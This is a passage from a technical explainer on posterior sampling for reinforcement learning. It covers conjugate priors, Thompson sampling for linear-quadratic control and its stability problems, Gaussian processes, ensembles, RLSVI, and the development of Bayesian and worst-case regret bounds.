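With the narrow prior, the robot's estimate is further from the true value, and the robot is more confident in it. The true value is 1.9 standard deviations above the posterior mean under the narrow prior, compared with 0.6 under the wide one.

If the noise is unknown as well, the conjugate choice is the matrix-normal inverse-Wishart prior, which extends the normal-gamma prior to several outputs at once. Let *Y* hold the next states, one per row, *W* the matrix of weights and Σ the covariance of the noise. The prior first gives a distribution for Σ and then one for *W* given Σ:

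$$\Sigma \sim \mathcal{IW}(\Psi_0, \nu_0), \qquad W \mid \Sigma \sim \mathcal{MN}(M_0, \Lambda_0^{-1}, \Sigma)$$

Here $M_0$ is a guess at the weights, $\Lambda_0$ sets the strength of that guess, $\Psi_0$ reflects the expected size of the noise, and $\nu_0$ is a pseudo-count for the noise. After *N* observations, the parameters become

$$\Lambda_N = \Lambda_0 + X^\top X, \qquad M_N = \Lambda_N^{-1}(\Lambda_0 M_0 + X^\top Y), \qquad \nu_N = \nu_0 + N$$

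$$\Psi_N = \Psi_0 + (Y - XM_N)^\top (Y - XM_N) + (M_N - M_0)^\top \Lambda_0 (M_N - M_0)$$

To sample a model, the agent draws Σ and then *W* given that Σ. As in the normal-gamma update, the last term adds to the estimated noise when the data conflict with the prior. With $\Lambda_0$ = 4, the robot's three observations add 2.75 to Ψ, and 1.44 of that comes from the distance between the prior and posterior means. With $\Lambda_0$ = 0.25, they add 0.59.

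The inputs can include nonlinear functions of the state, such as the sine of an angle, because the formulas only require the model to be linear in its weights. Two algorithms for larger tasks, MPC-PSRL and PSDRL, use a neural network to compute these inputs.

### From a draw to a controller

A sampled model is only useful if the agent can plan in it, and backward induction over a table is no longer possible. There is an exact solution when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain (2017), in *Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling*, consider systems in which the next state is $Ax + Bu$ plus noise and each step costs $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, so the agent pays for being away from the target and for using its controls. The matrices *Q* and *R* are known. The prior on *A* and *B* is a Gaussian cut off outside a bounded set,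 and the agent updates it by linear regression. After drawing *A* and *B*, it solves the Riccati equation for a matrix *S*:

$$S = Q + A^\top S A - A^\top S B (R + B^\top S B)^{-1} B^\top S A$$

The best control for the drawn system is then $u = Gx$ with $G = -(R + B^\top S B)^{-1} B^\top S A$. For the balancing robot, with *Q* = *R* = 1, the equation reduces to $S^2 - a^2 S - 1 = 0$, and the correction is −*kx* with *k* = *aS*/(1 + *S*). If the robot draws the true value of *a*, 1.2, then *k* = 0.79 and, apart from noise, its tilt at each step is 41% of what it was at the previous step.

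The agent redraws as in TSDE, but because it has no visits to count, it replaces the doubling condition with a test of remaining uncertainty. This test ends an episode when the determinant of the posterior covariance falls below half its value at the start of the episode.

### When a draw makes the system unstable

If the robot instead draws *a* = 0.2, which implies that its tilt will mostly correct itself, *k* is only 0.10. The real tilt is then multiplied by 1.10 at each step. After 50 steps it would be more than 100 times as large, and the cost, which depends on its square, more than 10,000 times. In a finite task with rewards between 0 and 1, a bad episode can lose at most *H*, but here the loss has no limit. Any draw below about 0.39 or above about 2.53 makes the robot unstable. Before any data, the chance of such a draw is 78% under the narrow prior and 68% under the wide one. After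 the three observations, the chances are still 25% and 8%. The growing tilt does give the robot a lot of information about *a*, provided that the robot survives until the next draw.

Centring the prior on the true system is not enough to prevent this. *Exact Asymptotics for Linear Quadratic Adaptive Control* (2020) reports a simulation in which the prior mean was the true system and each weight had a variance of 1. A Gaussian almost never produces a system that cannot be stabilised, so the agent could solve the Riccati equation for every draw, but its regret still rose rapidly at first. A controller that stabilises the drawn system may not stabilise the real one. The agent also drew a new system at every step, which may have added to the regret.

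Proofs usually deal with the problem by restricting the prior. Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain assume that the controller for any system in the prior's bounded set would stabilise the true one. They prove that Bayesian regret, the expected regret when the true system is itself drawn from the prior, grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. This was the first such result for linear-quadratic control. The assumption is demanding. A prior that confines the robot's *a* to values between 0.6 and 1.3 satisfies it, but one that extends down to 0 does not, because a robot that draws 0 makes no correction. Osband and Van Roy also prove a bound that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for linear-quadratic systems, but they assume outright that the state stays bounded.

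Switching between good controllers can also keep a system from returning to its target, because a stable system with several state variables can move far away before it returns, and the agent may switch during each excursion. Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues (2021), in *A modified Thompson sampling-based learning algorithm for unknown linear systems*, therefore impose a minimum episode length. They assume that any drawn controller, applied to any plausible system for *t* steps, multiplies the size of the state by at most $\alpha\delta^t$, where δ is below 1. If α is 10 and δ is 0.9, the agent has to keep each draw for about 22 steps before the state is certain to have shrunk. With *n* state variables and *m* controls, their bound on Bayesian regret grows like $(n+m)\sqrt{nT}$.

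Bounds on worst-case regret, which hold for every system in a class however unlikely under the prior, were harder to obtain. Abeille and Lazaric (2017), in *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, proved a bound of order $T^{2/3}$. The rate is limited because the agent has to redraw often enough to get favourable draws but seldom enough to keep the system under control. Kargin, Lale and colleagues (2022), in *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control*, improved this to $\sqrt{T}$ for systems with any number of dimensions. Their modified algorithm rejects draws outside a known set of stabilisable systems, adds random noise to its early controls to learn about every direction quickly, and keeps each draw for a fixed number of steps. For *n* state variables and *d* controls, the bound includes the factor $(n+d)^{n+d}$, which is 46,656 for four state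 variables and two controls. Under an extra condition on the optimal controller, the dependence on dimension is only polynomial.

Engineers can also use knowledge outside the prior. The version of posterior sampling in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) starts from a controller already known to stabilise the system. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) recommends switching to a safe controller whenever the state leaves a predefined region, because unstable controllers may occur during learning.

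### Gaussian processes

Many systems are too irregular for a linear model, and the designer may not know which features to include. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions, under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer chooses a mean, often zero, and a kernel *c*(*x*, *x*′), which gives the covariance between the values at two points. The kernel is a statement about smoothness, because for a zero-mean process

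$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big] = c(x,x) - 2c(x,x') + c(x',x')$$

The squared exponential kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2 / 2\ell^2)$, produces very smooth functions. With the length-scale ℓ set to 1, function values at points 0.1 apart typically differ by 0.10. Of the commonly used Matérn kernels, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|/\ell)$ produces the roughest functions, with a typical difference of 0.44 over the same distance.

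If *C* is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs and *c*(*x*) is the list of kernel values between *x* and those inputs, the posterior mean and covariance are

$$\mu(x) = c(x)^\top (C + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad c_{\text{post}}(x,x') = c(x,x') - c(x)^\top (C + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} c(x')$$

Suppose the agent observes a value of 1 at a single point, with a noise variance of 0.1. Under the squared exponential kernel, this raises its estimate to 0.80 at a distance of 0.5, but only to 0.01 at a distance of 3. A length-scale that is too long makes the agent overconfident about points it has never visited, while one that is too short makes it explore nearly everywhere.

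To draw a function, the agent can choose a set of points, compute the joint posterior distribution of the function's values there, and sample all the values together. Values sampled separately would be unrelated to one another and would not form a plausible function. If the planner also needs values at other points, these must be consistent with the values already drawn. A common shortcut approximates the Gaussian process by a weighted sum of random features, which turns the problem back into Bayesian linear regression.

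Exact inference is slow for large datasets because *C* has one row for every observed step, and the time to factorise it grows with the cube of the number of steps. A laptop can easily handle 100 episodes of 20 steps. For 100,000 steps, *C* has ten billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes, whereas linear regression on fifty features would still need only a 50 × 50 matrix.

The theory also had a gap, because most earlier proofs assumed a bounded state space even though Gaussian noise can push the state arbitrarily far. Regret bounds for Gaussian processes depend on the information gain, a measure of how much the observations can reveal about the dynamics. In an unbounded space, an agent could keep visiting states far from all its earlier data, so the largest possible information gain grows in proportion to *T* and the bounds no longer guarantee any learning.

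Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, closed this gap. They first prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/*T*, the agent never leaves a ball whose radius grows only like $\sqrt{\log T}$. Each episode starts near the origin, and a function drawn from the prior is unlikely to take very large values anywhere in a given ball, so the next state is unlikely to be far away either. They apply this argument step by step through the episode. Within the ball, they bound regret by the difference between the sampled and true dynamics at the states the agent visits. With $d$ state and action variables in total, Bayesian regret is at most of order

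$$H \sqrt{d\, \gamma_T\, T \log T}$$

where $\gamma_T$ is the expected information gain from the agent's own data within that ball. For the squared exponential kernel, this grows like $\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, it grows like *T* to the power (ν + *d*)/(2ν + *d*). In a task with two state variables and two action variables, the power is 0.9 for the roughest kernel they tested, with ν = 1/2. Halving the average regret per step would then take about a thousand times as many steps, compared with four times as many for the squared exponential. The guarantee is real in both cases, but for rough dynamics it promises very slow learning.

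Flynn and colleagues also simulated a navigation task of this size for 100 episodes, using four kernels. Regret grew at close to the predicted rates and was lower for smoother kernels. But Bayesian regret assumes that the true dynamics come from the prior, so the smoother kernels were also tested on easier tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that a designer should choose a smooth kernel for a given task.

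The proof requires a known reward function, a known noise level and a kernel whose variance is bounded everywhere. The last condition rules out the linear kernel, and with it linear-quadratic control. Combined with a mean of zero, it also makes the next state likely to be near the origin under the prior, wherever the agent is now, so runaway growth like the balancing robot's is extremely unlikely. Flynn and colleagues expect that kernels without this bound would require restricting the agent to stabilising policies.

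### Neural networks and ensembles

For most other models, the agent cannot calculate the posterior or draw from it exactly. Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, warn that naive approximations lead to linear regret, where the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate. One remedy is Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters a small step towards higher posterior probability and adds random noise. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) shows that, for bandits, regret can still grow at the best possible rate with this method if the sampler runs long enough. Jorge and colleagues extend the approach to MDPs and prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a broad class of posteriors, including some with several peaks, provided the posterior narrows fast enough as data accumulate.

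Their class includes some Bayesian neural networks, where the prior is a distribution over the network's weights, usually an independent Gaussian for each. The designer loses exact inference and can no longer easily tell what the prior assumes. A kernel's length-scale can be stated in metres or degrees, but it is hard to say what a Gaussian distribution over 100,000 weights implies about how a robot moves.

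Approximations that need less computation can be less accurate. Variational inference, which some lifelong-learning methods use to carry knowledge from task to task, replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, and some researchers treat the resulting variation in its predictions as a posterior. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the dropout rate is fixed, this variation is the same whether the agent has seen a set of data once or a thousand times, so an agent that relies on it cannot become more certain by repeating an observation.

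An ensemble is a set of networks, each trained on a different random version of the data. For each episode, the agent picks one network at random and acts on its predictions. In an ordinary ensemble, only the random starting weights resemble a prior, and training can erase the differences they create between the networks. For example, if the agent has never received a reward, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, which leaves the agent no reason to explore.

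Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer therefore add a fixed random function to each network. Training adjusts the network so that the sum of the two fits the data, but it never changes the random function. Where there are data the members agree, and elsewhere they keep their differences. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this gives exact posterior draws if the agent also adds fresh noise to the observed outputs and penalises large weights by the right amount. For the balancing robot with the wide prior, the procedure draws $\tilde a$ from the prior, replaces each *y* with a noisy copy $\tilde y$, and returns

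$$\frac{\sum_i x_i \tilde y_i + 0.25\,\tilde a}{6.25}$$

This has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.40, as in the table. With neural networks, the match is no longer exact.

The random functions seem to matter in practice. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that they were crucial for improving on ordinary ensembles in predicting several outputs jointly, which an agent needs from a draw to plan over many states. However, the functions in this test came from the process that generated the data, so the prior was exactly right. Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the fixed functions to differ from one another as much as possible and found that agents learned from less data than with purely random ones. An ensemble of ten networks still offers only ten hypotheses at a time, and the agent may not explore the part of the task it needs to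 if none of them makes that part look attractive.

### Sampling values instead of models

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer used their ensembles to predict values, so their agent never builds a model of the environment. The idea comes from randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proposed for value functions that are linear in a set of features. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step. At each step *h*, it fits the weights of $Q_h$ to all transitions it has seen at that step:

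$$\theta_h = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \Big( r_i + w_i + \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s'_i, a') - Q_\theta(s_i, a_i) \Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} \|\theta - \tilde\theta_h\|^2$$

The $w_i$ are random numbers with variance σ², and $\tilde\theta_h$ is a draw from a Gaussian prior with variance λ. These random terms turn ordinary regression into a way to sample one plausible value function. At each step of the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest value under that function.

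RLSVI uses the perturbed values at step *h* + 1 as targets at step *h*, so uncertainty about distant rewards reaches the states that lead to them. If one state always leads to another without reward, the two have the same value, and the agent should be equally uncertain about both. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer show that several popular variational methods instead fit the first state's value as if it were independent of the second's, and end up with no uncertainty about the first. In RLSVI, a high sampled value for the second state raises the sampled value of the first, which makes deep exploration possible.

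The prior in RLSVI consists of the features, the prior mean and the variance λ, and it describes values rather than dynamics. A designer who knows a robot's weight or the location of the walls cannot directly include that knowledge, and a prior on values may no longer make sense if the rewards change. RLSVI also treats its targets as the true values plus Gaussian noise, although the targets depend on the agent's own estimates for later steps. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes the draws as samples from a proxy for the posterior.

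The same paper proves a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{SAHK}$ for a tabular version of RLSVI, averaged over a particular uninformative prior. This is a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ above a known lower bound on worst-case regret, though the two are not strictly comparable. The bound does not cover neural networks, where RLSVI was meant to be practical.

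## Proofs about total regret

The bound for tabular RLSVI applies to regret averaged over a prior, as do most of the bounds proved for PSRL. Averages are much easier to work with than guarantees for a single MDP because PSRL samples each MDP from the posterior, which is also the distribution of the true MDP given the data.

### Why the unknown best policy drops out

Given the history at the start of episode *k*, the true MDP $M^*$ and the sampled MDP $M_k$ have the same distribution, as in the argument for probability matching. Regret depends on the best policy, and the main obstacle to a regret proof is that the agent never observes which policy is best. Osband and colleagues used the shared distribution to remove this obstacle.

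Let $V_M^{\pi}$ be the expected reward of policy π over one episode in the MDP *M*, and let $V_M^*$ be the value of the best policy in *M*. Because $\pi_k$ is the best policy for $M_k$, the regret in episode *k* can be split into two parts:

$$V_{M^*}^{*} - V_{M^*}^{\pi_k} = \big(V_{M^*}^{*} - V_{M_k}^{*}\big) + \big(V_{M_k}^{\pi_k} - V_{M^*}^{\pi_k}\big)$$

The first bracket compares the best achievable values in two MDPs with the same distribution, so its expectation is zero. The second is the reward the agent's policy would earn in the sampled MDP minus the reward it earns in the true one. The agent follows this policy, so its observations give it direct information about both rewards.

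For example, on the commuter's first morning, her draw and the true *p* are both uniform between 0 and 1. She takes the lane when the draw is above 2/3, which happens a third of the time. The lane is then worth 0.75 on average in the sampled MDP but 0.45 in reality, so her expected regret is a third of the 0.3 difference, or 0.1. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since the better road is worth 0.65 on average and the roads she chooses are worth 0.55.

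The two calculations agree only on average over the prior. If the bridge is in fact open on 80% of mornings, her expected regret on the first morning is 0.08, but the second bracket is 0.01.

### From one-step errors to a bound

The gap between the two values builds up one step at a time. When the agent takes an action, the sampled MDP may be wrong about the mean reward and about the probabilities of the next state. The gap at step *h* is this one-step error plus the expected gap at the next state. Repeating the argument to the end of the episode gives

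$$V_{M_k}^{\pi_k} - V_{M^*}^{\pi_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big(\bar r_k - \bar r^* + (P_k - P^*)V_{k,h+1}\Big)\right]$$

where $V_{k,h+1}$ is the value function of the sampled MDP from the next step on, and $PV$ is short for the expected value of *V* at the next state under *P*. Each term refers to the state and action the agent encounters at step *h* in the true MDP. If the sample is badly wrong about a region the agent never enters, the mistake adds nothing to this sum. Where the agent does go, it collects data that reduce the error next time.

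Suppose that after *n* visits to a state and action, the one-step error is at most about $c/\sqrt{n}$. The first *N* visits then contribute at most about $2c\sqrt{N}$. The total is largest when the agent spreads its *T* steps evenly over all *SA* pairs, so regret is at most about

$$2c\sqrt{SAT}$$

If transitions can differ from step to step, the agent has *SAH* combinations to learn about, and the bound becomes $2c\sqrt{SAHT}$. Either way, average regret per episode falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The proofs below differ mainly in how small they make *c*.

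### Why the first bounds were loose

Osband and colleagues used UCRL2's sets of plausible MDPs to limit the one-step error. Each set contains the true MDP with high probability. Because the set depends only on the history, it contains the sampled MDP with the same probability. PSRL itself never uses these sets, so loose limits weaken the regret bound but don't change the agent's behavior.

The limit on the total error in the transition probabilities is of order $\sqrt{S/n}$, and the value of the next state is between 0 and *H*, so *c* is about $H\sqrt{S}$. Bayesian regret is therefore at most of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds for any prior, as long as the true MDP is drawn from it.

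The factor of $\sqrt{S}$ comes from bounding the error for every possible value function at once. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong calculate how much this increases the error when all next states are equally likely. With 100 next states, 10,000 observations and a horizon of 20, the average error in the expected value of a function chosen in advance is at most 0.1, but the largest error over all functions with values between 0 and 20 averages about 0.8.

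Osband and Van Roy argue that UCRL2 and similar algorithms have this disadvantage in practice, because they plan with the loose sets. Their example is a task without decisions, in which the agent moves from the start to one of many states at random and receives a reward of 0 or 1 there. Suppose there are 100 states and the agent has visited each about ten times, over 1,000 episodes. If it allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error for each state's reward is 0.32. An optimistic agent that adds this much to every state overestimates the value of the task by 0.32. But errors in different states mostly cancel, so the standard error of the average is only 0.03. The agent therefore adds too much by a factor of ten, the square root of the number of states.

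In simulations of this task, UCRL2's estimates got worse as the number of states grew, even when the algorithm was given the exact transitions, while PSRL's estimates stayed stable. A similar problem arises when an agent is optimistic about every step of a long episode at once.

An optimistic algorithm could use a set of the right shape, an ellipsoid instead of a box. But planning over such a set can be NP-hard for one-step problems with linear rewards, meaning no efficient method is known or expected. Osband and Van Roy suspect the same is true of MDPs but do not prove it.

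This is a good argument against optimism over sets of MDPs, but it does not apply to all optimistic algorithms. UCBVI, which also dates from 2017, adds bonuses directly to its value estimates and achieves the best possible worst-case rate. Osband and Van Roy also prove that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice any bound proved in the standard way for an optimistic algorithm. Goo and Hong point out that this result does not cover UCBVI, because UCBVI's optimistic values need not belong to any single MDP. UCBVI's rate therefore does not automatically apply to PSRL.

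### Two partial improvements

Osband and Van Roy removed the factor of $\sqrt{S}$ for independent Dirichlet priors. If the pseudo-counts and observations for an action add up to *n*, the expected value of the next state varies between draws at most about as much as a normal variable with standard deviation $H/\sqrt{n}$, regardless of the number of states. This makes *c* about *H* and gives a bound of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$.

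They conjectured that the right value of *c* was only about $\sqrt{H}$. The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and *H*, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. This variance is the sum of contributions from the episode's *H* steps, so the average contribution is at most *H*/4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{H}/2$. Their proof instead allowed for an error proportional to *H* at every step, as if the agent could lose a whole episode's reward at each one.

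*Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) uses information theory instead. Its proof relies on the information ratio, which is the square of an episode's expected regret divided by the information the episode provides about some learning target. If this ratio never exceeds Γ and the agent's initial uncertainty about the target is *I*, Bayesian regret over *K* episodes is at most $\sqrt{K\Gamma I}$, because the total information the agent gains about the target cannot exceed *I*.

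The exact MDP is a poor target because specifying continuous probabilities exactly takes infinite information. Hao and Lattimore (2022) therefore divided MDPs into groups in which a policy optimal for one member is nearly optimal for the others. They replaced the true MDP with a surrogate that depends only on the true MDP's group and the history. However, the lemma they used to construct the surrogate did not apply. Moradipari and colleagues repaired the proof by defining the surrogate as the solution to an optimisation problem. They also gave counterexamples to part of Hao and Lattimore's argument about linear models.

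Their own bound for finite MDPs is of order $\lambda\sqrt{HSAT}$ when transitions can differ between steps. The value diameter, λ, reflects how much the optimal value varies between states, plus the range of a single reward. It is at most $H + 1$ and can be much smaller. If the horizon $H$ is 100 but the agent can get from any state to any other in about five steps, λ is at most about 6. The bound is then better than the one in the general conjecture, which has $\sqrt{H} = 10$ in place of λ.

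The bound holds only under demanding conditions. The prior must treat different steps as independent, and rewards as independent of transitions. Unlimited experience with PSRL must be enough to identify the true MDP. The optimal policy must also have some chance of taking nearly every action in every state, which rules out the usual deterministic policies. This last condition can hold if the agent considers only ε-greedy policies. The bound also includes a constant, $T_0$, that depends on the prior, and Moradipari and colleagues warn that this constant may dominate the bound in practice.

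Goo and Hong explain why this approach does not easily give a sharp bound for every prior. In their example, the agent reaches one of *A* states at random and has to pick the right one of *A* actions there. Under the first prior, the same action is right in every state, so the agent has little to learn, but each failure rules out only one action. Under the second, each state has its own right action, which is one of two candidates. The agent has far more to learn, but one try in a state reveals the right action there. The product of information ratio and uncertainty is moderate under both priors, but a proof that takes the worst value of each factor separately combines the slow learning of the first prior with the large uncertainty of the second.

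### The empirical-reference step

In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved a bound for every prior, including priors that link all the rewards and transitions. It applies to PSRL in its original form, with one unmodified draw per episode. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, Bayesian regret is at most

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^2$$

The difficulty had been that the agent calculates $V_k$ from the same draw as $P_k$. A draw that exaggerates the chance of reaching some state may also exaggerate what that state is worth, so the errors need not average out as they would for a fixed function. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies of the next states, $\hat p$, between the sampled and true probabilities:

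$$(P_k - P^*)V_k = (P_k - \hat p)V_k + (\hat p - P^*)V^* + (\hat p - P^*)(V_k - V^*)$$

The middle term compares the observed frequencies with the true ones, using the optimal value function of the true MDP. That function doesn't depend on the data, so standard concentration inequalities bound the error without a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

The first term is the same comparison for the sampled MDP. Goo and Hong define a test that an MDP passes if the next-state values it predicts, using its own value function, are close to the averages in the data. The true MDP nearly always passes. Given the history, the sampled MDP has the same distribution as the true MDP, so it passes equally often.

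The last term still has to cover all possible functions, at the cost of a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. But it involves only the difference between two value functions, and this difference tends to shrink as the agent learns. Goo and Hong show that its variance, summed over an episode, is at most 2*H* times the sum of that episode's one-step errors and regret. If *R* is the total error over all episodes, the result is an inequality of roughly the form

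$$R \le a + \sqrt{bR}$$

with *a* of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ and *b* of order $S^2AH^2$. Because $\sqrt{bR}$ is at most (*R* + *b*)/2, it follows that *R* ≤ 2*a* + *b*. The extra cost of having many states is therefore confined to *b*, which grows with the number of episodes only through logarithms.

When transitions can differ from step to step, no algorithm has a better leading term on the worst prior. When they are the same at every step, which is common, the best possible rate is lower, at $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, and the main theorem leaves a gap of $\sqrt{H}$. Goo and Hong close this gap in an appendix. If the prior includes only MDPs whose transitions and rewards are the same at every step, the proof can pool observations from all steps, and the bound becomes

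$$H\sqrt{SAK} + SAH(S+H)$$

The first term is the rate Osband and Van Roy conjectured for independent Dirichlet priors. Goo and Hong prove it for any prior of this kind when rewards are between 0 and 1.

| Proof | Prior | Transitions | Leading term | Factor above best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Any | Same at every step | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | Independent Dirichlet | Same at every step | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
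| Moradipari and colleagues, 2023 | Independent steps, further conditions | Can differ | $\lambda H\sqrt{SAK}$ | Up to about $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Any | Can differ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | None |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Any | Same at every step | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ | None |

These factors have a large effect because the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given average regret grows with the square of the bound. With ten states and a horizon of 20, the leading term from 2013 requires 200 times as many episodes as the best possible rate, and the one from 2017 requires 20 times as many.

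Goo and Hong also cover linear-mixture MDPs, in which the transition probabilities at each step are a combination of known functions with *d* unknown weights. If the agent knows the rewards, the bound is of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, regardless of the number of states. All their results assume exact posterior draws and exact planning, so they do not apply to ensembles or other approximations.

### How soon the bound becomes useful

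The term $S^2AH^2$ doesn't affect the long-run rate, but it can be very large. Take a small task with 10 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 20 and transitions that can differ between steps, and ignore constants and logarithms:

| Episodes | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $S^2AH^2$ | Sum | Largest possible regret, *HK* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 220,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 63,000 | 200,000 | 263,000 | 200,000 |
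| 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 632,000 | 200,000 | 832,000 | 20,000,000 |

The second term is larger until $K = S^3AH$, or 100,000 episodes. For about the first 13,700 episodes, the sum is above *HK*, so the bound does not rule out an agent that earns nothing when it could earn the maximum in every episode. After 100,000 episodes, the bound still allows an average loss of 4 per episode, out of a maximum of 20.

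PSRL may do much better than this. On the worst prior, every algorithm may have regret of order *HK* for roughly the first *SAH* = 1,000 episodes. Between 1,000 and 13,700 episodes, the bound is weak because the proof is not sharp enough, and Goo and Hong consider this a gap still to close. When transitions are the same at every step, the second term is only 30,000, and the bound falls below *HK* after about 1,800 episodes.

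Including the constants and logarithms makes the bounds much weaker. With the logarithmic factors from Goo and Hong's proof and every unspecified constant set to 1, the leading term dominates the bound only after more than 90 million episodes. Osband and Van Roy's 2017 bound, $10H\sqrt{SAT\log(4SAT)}$, has explicit constants. In a task of the same size, it falls below the largest possible regret after about 2.3 million episodes.

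These proofs provide almost no evidence about jumpstart or early learning, where a prior from earlier tasks should help most. Showing the benefit of a good prior also requires a bound that depends on the prior, rather than one that is the same for every prior.

### What an average can hide

An agent with low Bayesian regret can still do very badly in an MDP that is unlikely under its prior. Suppose the commuter is 99.9% sure that the bridge is open on half of all mornings, and gives a 0.1% probability to it being open on 80% of them. The lane is the better road only in the second case, so she takes it one morning in a thousand. If the second case is true, she will wait about 1,000 mornings on average before she first tries the lane, and lose about 120 punctual arrivals as a result. That loss adds only 0.12 to her Bayesian regret, because she gives this case a probability of 1 in 1,000.

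If Bayesian regret is at most *B*, the expected regret in an MDP with prior probability *q* is at most *B*/*q*. For a fixed *q*, regret therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, but it can be up to 1/*q* times the average over the prior, or a thousand times if *q* is 0.001. With a continuous prior, such as a Dirichlet distribution, each MDP has probability zero, so the inequality gives no guarantee for any particular MDP.

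A Bayesian regret bound that holds for any prior is therefore weaker than a worst-case bound, which implies the same bound on Bayesian regret for every prior over the MDPs it covers. Osband and Van Roy think, but do not prove, that PSRL may have a worst-case guarantee if its prior is suitably vague. One reason is that PSRL learned the best policy in every run on a chain MDP designed to be hard.

### Variants with worst-case guarantees

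For a single fixed MDP, the first bracket in the regret formula no longer averages to zero. If the draws are too pessimistic, the bracket can stay positive for a long time. Worst-case proofs therefore usually analyze a modified algorithm whose estimates are optimistic often enough.

One way is to draw several samples and use the most favourable. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation 16% of the time, while the highest of 30 independent draws does so more than 99% of the time. Agrawal and Jia (2017) used this idea for tasks that never reset. Their algorithm takes several draws from a Dirichlet posterior that is deliberately wider than the data justify, then chooses among them optimistically (Xu, Wei and Chen, *OPSRL-SSP*, 2026). Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (OPSRL; Tiapkin and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to episodes of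 fixed length. The number of draws it needs grows only logarithmically, and it achieves the best possible worst-case rate.

The OPSRL-SSP algorithm, from November 2026, extends this to stochastic shortest path problems, in which an episode lasts until the agent reaches a goal and the agent tries to keep the total cost low. An earlier version of PSRL for these problems had a bound a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ above the best possible rate. Xu, Wei and Chen make three changes:

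- They add an imaginary state with a lower cost than any real state could have, and give every action some pseudo-counts for reaching it.
- They divide all the counts by a factor that widens the posterior.
- They increase the number of draws slowly over time, because no fixed horizon exists from which to calculate it in advance.

If the best policy's expected cost is at most *B* from every state, then with high probability the regret is at most of order $B\sqrt{SAK} + BS^2A$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches the lower bound.

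The settings in the proof make the agent extremely optimistic. With 10 states, 5 actions and a 5% allowed chance of failure, the agent needs about 6,200 visits before real observations of an action outnumber the imaginary ones, even before including a further constant in the formula. In Xu, Wei and Chen's simulations, the algorithm was competitive with the earlier version of PSRL and with the best optimistic algorithms, so the stronger guarantee gave no clear practical advantage.

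*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) presents PSQL, an algorithm that uses no model of the environment. PSQL keeps a normal distribution for the value of each action in each state at each step. To act, it draws one value for every available action and takes the action with the highest draw. It then updates its estimate for that action towards a target, the observed reward plus an estimate of the next state's value.

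It was hard to choose how optimistic the target should be. If the agent used a single draw, an optimistic estimate at one step would depend on an optimistic estimate at the next, so the probabilities would multiply. If each of 20 steps had a 16% chance of being optimistic, the chance that all of them were would be about 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>. If the agent used the highest of several draws both to act and to calculate targets, the errors could grow exponentially. By Agrawal and colleagues' rough argument, even two draws would multiply the error by about 1,000 over 20 steps. PSQL therefore uses a single draw to act, but calculates the target by picking the action with the best average estimate and taking the highest of several draws for that action.

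With high probability, PSQL's regret is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is a factor of *H* above the lower bound, so with a horizon of 20, it takes 400 times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret. The proof also requires PSQL to sample values from a very wide distribution. For the same horizon, the standard deviation starts above 700, although no value can exceed 20, and falls below 1 only after about half a million visits. A simpler version with a single draw in the target did better in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, but they could not prove a bound for it.

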